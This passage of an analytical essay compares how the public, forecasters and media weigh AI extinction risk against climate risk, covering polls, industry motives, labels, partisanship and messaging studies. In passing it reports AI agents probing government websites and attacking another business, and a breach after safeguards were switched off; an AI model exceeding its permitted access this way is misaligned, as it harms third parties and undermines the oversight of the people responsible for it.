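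Loss of control over AI has almost all of these qualities. Climate change has fewer, since everyone knows what a hot summer feels like. Yet people name AI as a cause of extinction less often than climate change, so Slovic's two qualities can't be the whole explanation. People may be naming the risk they have heard about for longest. In 2016 only 5% of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, and YouGov (2023) found that the share rose by ten points after ChatGPT put AI constantly in the news. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

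Forecasters rank the two dangers the other way round. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports forecasts from Metaculus of what would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Forecasters gave AI a 41% chance, nuclear war 33% and climate change 5%. They estimated each cause separately, and the probabilities for all five causes add up to 109%, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, the forecasters thought AI was about eight times as likely as climate change to be the cause.

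Mandel also found that AI doesn't fit the old pattern in which the public fears what experts consider safe. A group of 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, while AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put it at 3%. He concludes that experts and the public agree that AI is the greatest danger. The two estimates are close, but the YouGov and Rethink Priorities surveys contradict his claim that both groups rank AI first.

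Dread partly justifies treating two risks differently. The expected number of deaths understates how bad a danger is if people never agreed to it and it could kill everyone at once, and the break-even formula doesn't account for consent. Unfamiliarity is a reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

Psychologists also study *psychological distance*, the sense that something will happen later, elsewhere or to other people. YouGov (2026) found that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46% expected negative effects on society, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. In another YouGov poll, on climate change, 41% expected a large amount of harm to the world, but only 22% of adults under 30 and 14% of older adults expected that much harm to themselves within 50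 years. Since people see both risks as distant, distance can't explain why they treat the two differently.

### Companies that warn about their own product

Oil companies spent decades playing down the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI companies say openly that theirs might end civilisation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the AI companies are being just as self-serving. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making.

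Kayser-Bril says cigarette makers defended themselves by asking for more research, and technology companies still do this about harms that have already happened. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame those companies' products for addiction. But when the subject is extinction, executives ask for no further research and emphasize the danger themselves, which even the nuclear industry never tried. He thinks this emphasis on extinction helps the companies by making discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and by suggesting that only the people who built these systems can control them.

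His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of an extinction warning signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

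Some of Kayser-Bril's details fit the evidence poorly. Meta is a poor example of a company that talks up extinction, since Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, was among the best-known critics of that fear. Kayser-Bril also writes that a few years ago government documents never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks, citing the United States in 2016 as an example. But a White House report from October 2016 mentioned that superintelligent machines might leave humanity extinct, while advising that this worry should have little influence on policy.

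The main reply to him is that some warnings go against the interests of the people who give them. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that only wanted to advertise its power could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. Other warnings come from people who have no need to distract anyone from a company's present harms. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is a university professor.

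This reply is stronger for the scientists than for the companies. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another business, when it had lawsuits and customers to consider as well as the risk to humanity. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a year after its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril's theory predicts this combination of warning about the danger in general and opposing a particular rule. Anthropic, however, cautiously supported the amended bill. The pauses and the lobbying are on record, but any account of the motives behind them is conjecture.

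A speaker's interests are a good reason to check a claim but not to reject it. Courts give extra weight to an admission that hurts the person making it. By that rule, an oil company's private admission that warming was real was strong evidence. An AI executive's warning is harder to weigh because it can attract both regulators and investors. Outsiders are better off looking at test results and incident records.

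### "Code red" and "doomer"

On 9 August 2021, the IPCC published its latest full assessment of climate science, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it "a code red for humanity". He later said that the world was on a "highway to climate hell" and that the era of "global boiling" had arrived. Some people thought he was exaggerating, but he continued to speak for the UN on climate, and nobody expected him to attach a probability to "code red".

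People who warn about AI often give a probability, and critics then ask where it came from. Outlets including the BBC, CBS, the Guardian and Axios covered the estimate of above 10% given by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, according to SmarterArticles. Critics objected mostly to the method behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that no such estimate is reliable enough to guide policy. People are more likely to ask for the basis of a percentage than of a metaphor, even though the percentage is more informative.

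The labels are different too. Critics call someone a "doomer" for thinking that AI has a substantial chance of ending humanity, even if that person works full-time to prevent it. In climate debates, the word usually means someone who thinks it is too late to act, while people who call for action are usually dismissed as "alarmists". The AI label therefore makes a warning sound like despair. This is an impression from common usage. To measure whether the label reduces people's credibility, a researcher would have to show one audience the same speaker using equally strong words about each risk.

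Guterres is a partial counterexample. In June 2023 he called the alarm bells over AI "deafening" and said that people must take scientists' warnings about extinction seriously, and this did not damage his reputation either. How people react to such a warning may depend more on the speaker's office than on the subject.

There was also good reason not to challenge what Guterres said in 2021, because he was introducing a report by 234 authors that cited more than 14,000 studies. Nobody warning of extinction from AI can point to anything similar. But the report justified only claims based on its findings, and it would not have justified a claim that warming was about to wipe out the human race.

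In September 2026, Bhattacharya and Bera, two journalists at the Indian newspaper Mint, came close to that claim in *Our house is on fire*, an edition of their climate newsletter. They discuss AI executives' estimates of a 10–25% chance that AI will destabilise civilisation or end human life within about a decade. They call these figures "unscientific in their mathematical basis" but high enough to take seriously, and then ask why everyone neglects a catastrophe with "even greater odds". They give a 50% chance that the world will warm by 2.6°C by 2100 even if governments keep their pledges, a 33% chance of at least 3°C under business as usual, and a 10% chance of 3.6°C.

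These are the odds of a temperature, whereas the AI figures are the odds of a disaster. To compare them, a reader needs to know how likely each temperature is to end civilisation. Bhattacharya and Bera deal with this in one sentence, which holds that lasting warming of 2°C or more "basically means sayonara for humans". They cite nothing for it, and the IPCC has never forecast it. If 2.6°C has a 50% chance of happening, it would need a 20% chance of ending humanity just to match the low end of the AI estimates:

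0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The newsletter questions the basis of the AI number but not of its own claim about extinction from climate change. The climate claim has less support, because the AI number is at least acknowledged to be a guess. This is a small, clear example of the first complaint, that AI risk has to meet a standard of evidence that climate risk does not. The newsletter could have supported the claim that climate harm is far more certain than harm from AI, since it also reports deadly heatwaves and a glacier collapse that had just flooded part of Nepal.

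A month later, in *Living in the era of the polycrisis*, the same writers, Bhattacharya and Bera, reported a very different ranking without objecting to it. They wrote that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* had listed AI and nuclear war among the threats that could cause extinction, and placed climate change one level below. The commission measured each threat in years of healthy life lost, and gave AI 10.4 billion, nuclear war 9.35 billion and climate change 1.89 billion. Each number is the gap between a plausible best case and a plausible worst case, so it doesn't include how likely the worst case is. Spread over eight billion people, 10.4 billion years is only about 1.3 years each, which is hard to reconcile with extinction. The ranking shows that some doctors now put AI above climate change, but it doesn't establish which risk is greater.

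*Notes from the other existential risk*, a newsletter essay by a longtime climate campaigner, warns AI advocates against treating a single threshold as decisive. Climate campaigners made 1.5°C of warming sound like the edge of a cliff, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The essay suggests that arguing about exactly when artificial general intelligence will arrive may cause the same problem, since AI probably won't turn from safe to dangerous overnight.

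### Parties, China and the bill

So far, AI divides Americans by party much less than climate change does. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 17% of people on the left and the same share on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They differed more on whether to pause AI development, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported.

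Party loyalty explains a lot of what politicians say, but it is not a reason to accept or reject evidence. AI may also become a partisan issue. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and that President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead. If voters start to take their views on AI from those two men, the partisan gap could come to look like the one on climate, though it is too early to know.

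Competition with China creates pressure against caution about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted companies to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government would struggle to do both.

The argument that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway is a legitimate one about policy, because if the rival does, one country's restraint removes less of the risk and the break-even probability rises. But it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. American senators used a similar argument against the Kyoto Protocol, though it applies somewhat differently to climate. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting does a little good whatever China does, whereas a single reckless AI developer could undo everyone else's precautions.

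The argument also depends on a guess about how China will behave. *Notes from the other existential risk* says climate campaigners long saw China as a saboteur, with some justification, because it resisted binding targets and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, though it is still the largest emitter. The essay suggests that talk of a race suits American companies that would rather avoid strict rules at home. This is a conjecture about motive, much like Kayser-Bril's.

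The two risks also differ in who would pay for restraint. Cutting emissions costs almost everyone who buys fuel, while slowing AI would at first cost a few companies and their investors. That ought to make voters more willing to support AI restraint, and in the Politico poll 48% favoured a pause while 31% wanted development to continue. But the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot to lose will organise better than a large group whose members each have a little to gain, and if so, a popular rule can still fail.

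The climate campaigner thinks AI's benefits make the problem harder, since "nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer". Fossil fuels also had large benefits, heating homes and powering hospitals for most of the last century. But wind and solar power can now replace much of what coal does, while nothing yet replaces a more capable AI model. Halting AI would therefore mean giving up more, which raises the break-even probability of a halt. Who makes that sacrifice is a question of fairness and doesn't change how much evidence there is.

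### Does alarm persuade people?

*Notes from the other existential risk* claims that climate campaigners relied too much on fear, and that constant talk of doom produced denial and helplessness. This claim is based on a campaigner's experience, not on measurement. The experimental evidence is more mixed. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, and found that the messages generally persuaded people and showed no sign of backfiring.

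Fear seems to spread messages about climate change without making people do much about it. The largest test of climate messages is a 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, who tried eleven kinds on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased online sharing of climate information the most, by 12 percentage points. Messages that made climate change feel closer increased belief in it the most, but only by about 2 points. None of the eleven made people work harder at a dull task that earned money for planting trees, and several made them do less.

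The evidence on AI is thinner. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but it did not test these explanations. Anthropic found a similar order in a survey cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, with 64% worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI going rogue.

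Given these results, an advocate might sensibly talk about jobs and children first. But the results are about persuasion, and a danger is no less likely because people dislike hearing about it. Someone who believes that extinction is the main risk would mislead the public by mentioning only unemployment.

Advocates who can't persuade people with words sometimes hope that a crisis will bring change. The campaigner thinks climate history is discouraging here too, because Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 changed policy far less than people expected. The essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement and a set of ready-to-use ideas at the same time. It describes the reaction to the Hugging Face breach as following the usual pattern, with a few days of shock, then the reply that OpenAI had switched the safeguards off on purpose,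 then other news. On this view, AI has plenty of policy proposals but lacks a movement. That may be too pessimistic about crises, since a scare over one model's hacking ability helped produce an American executive order, although only a voluntary one.
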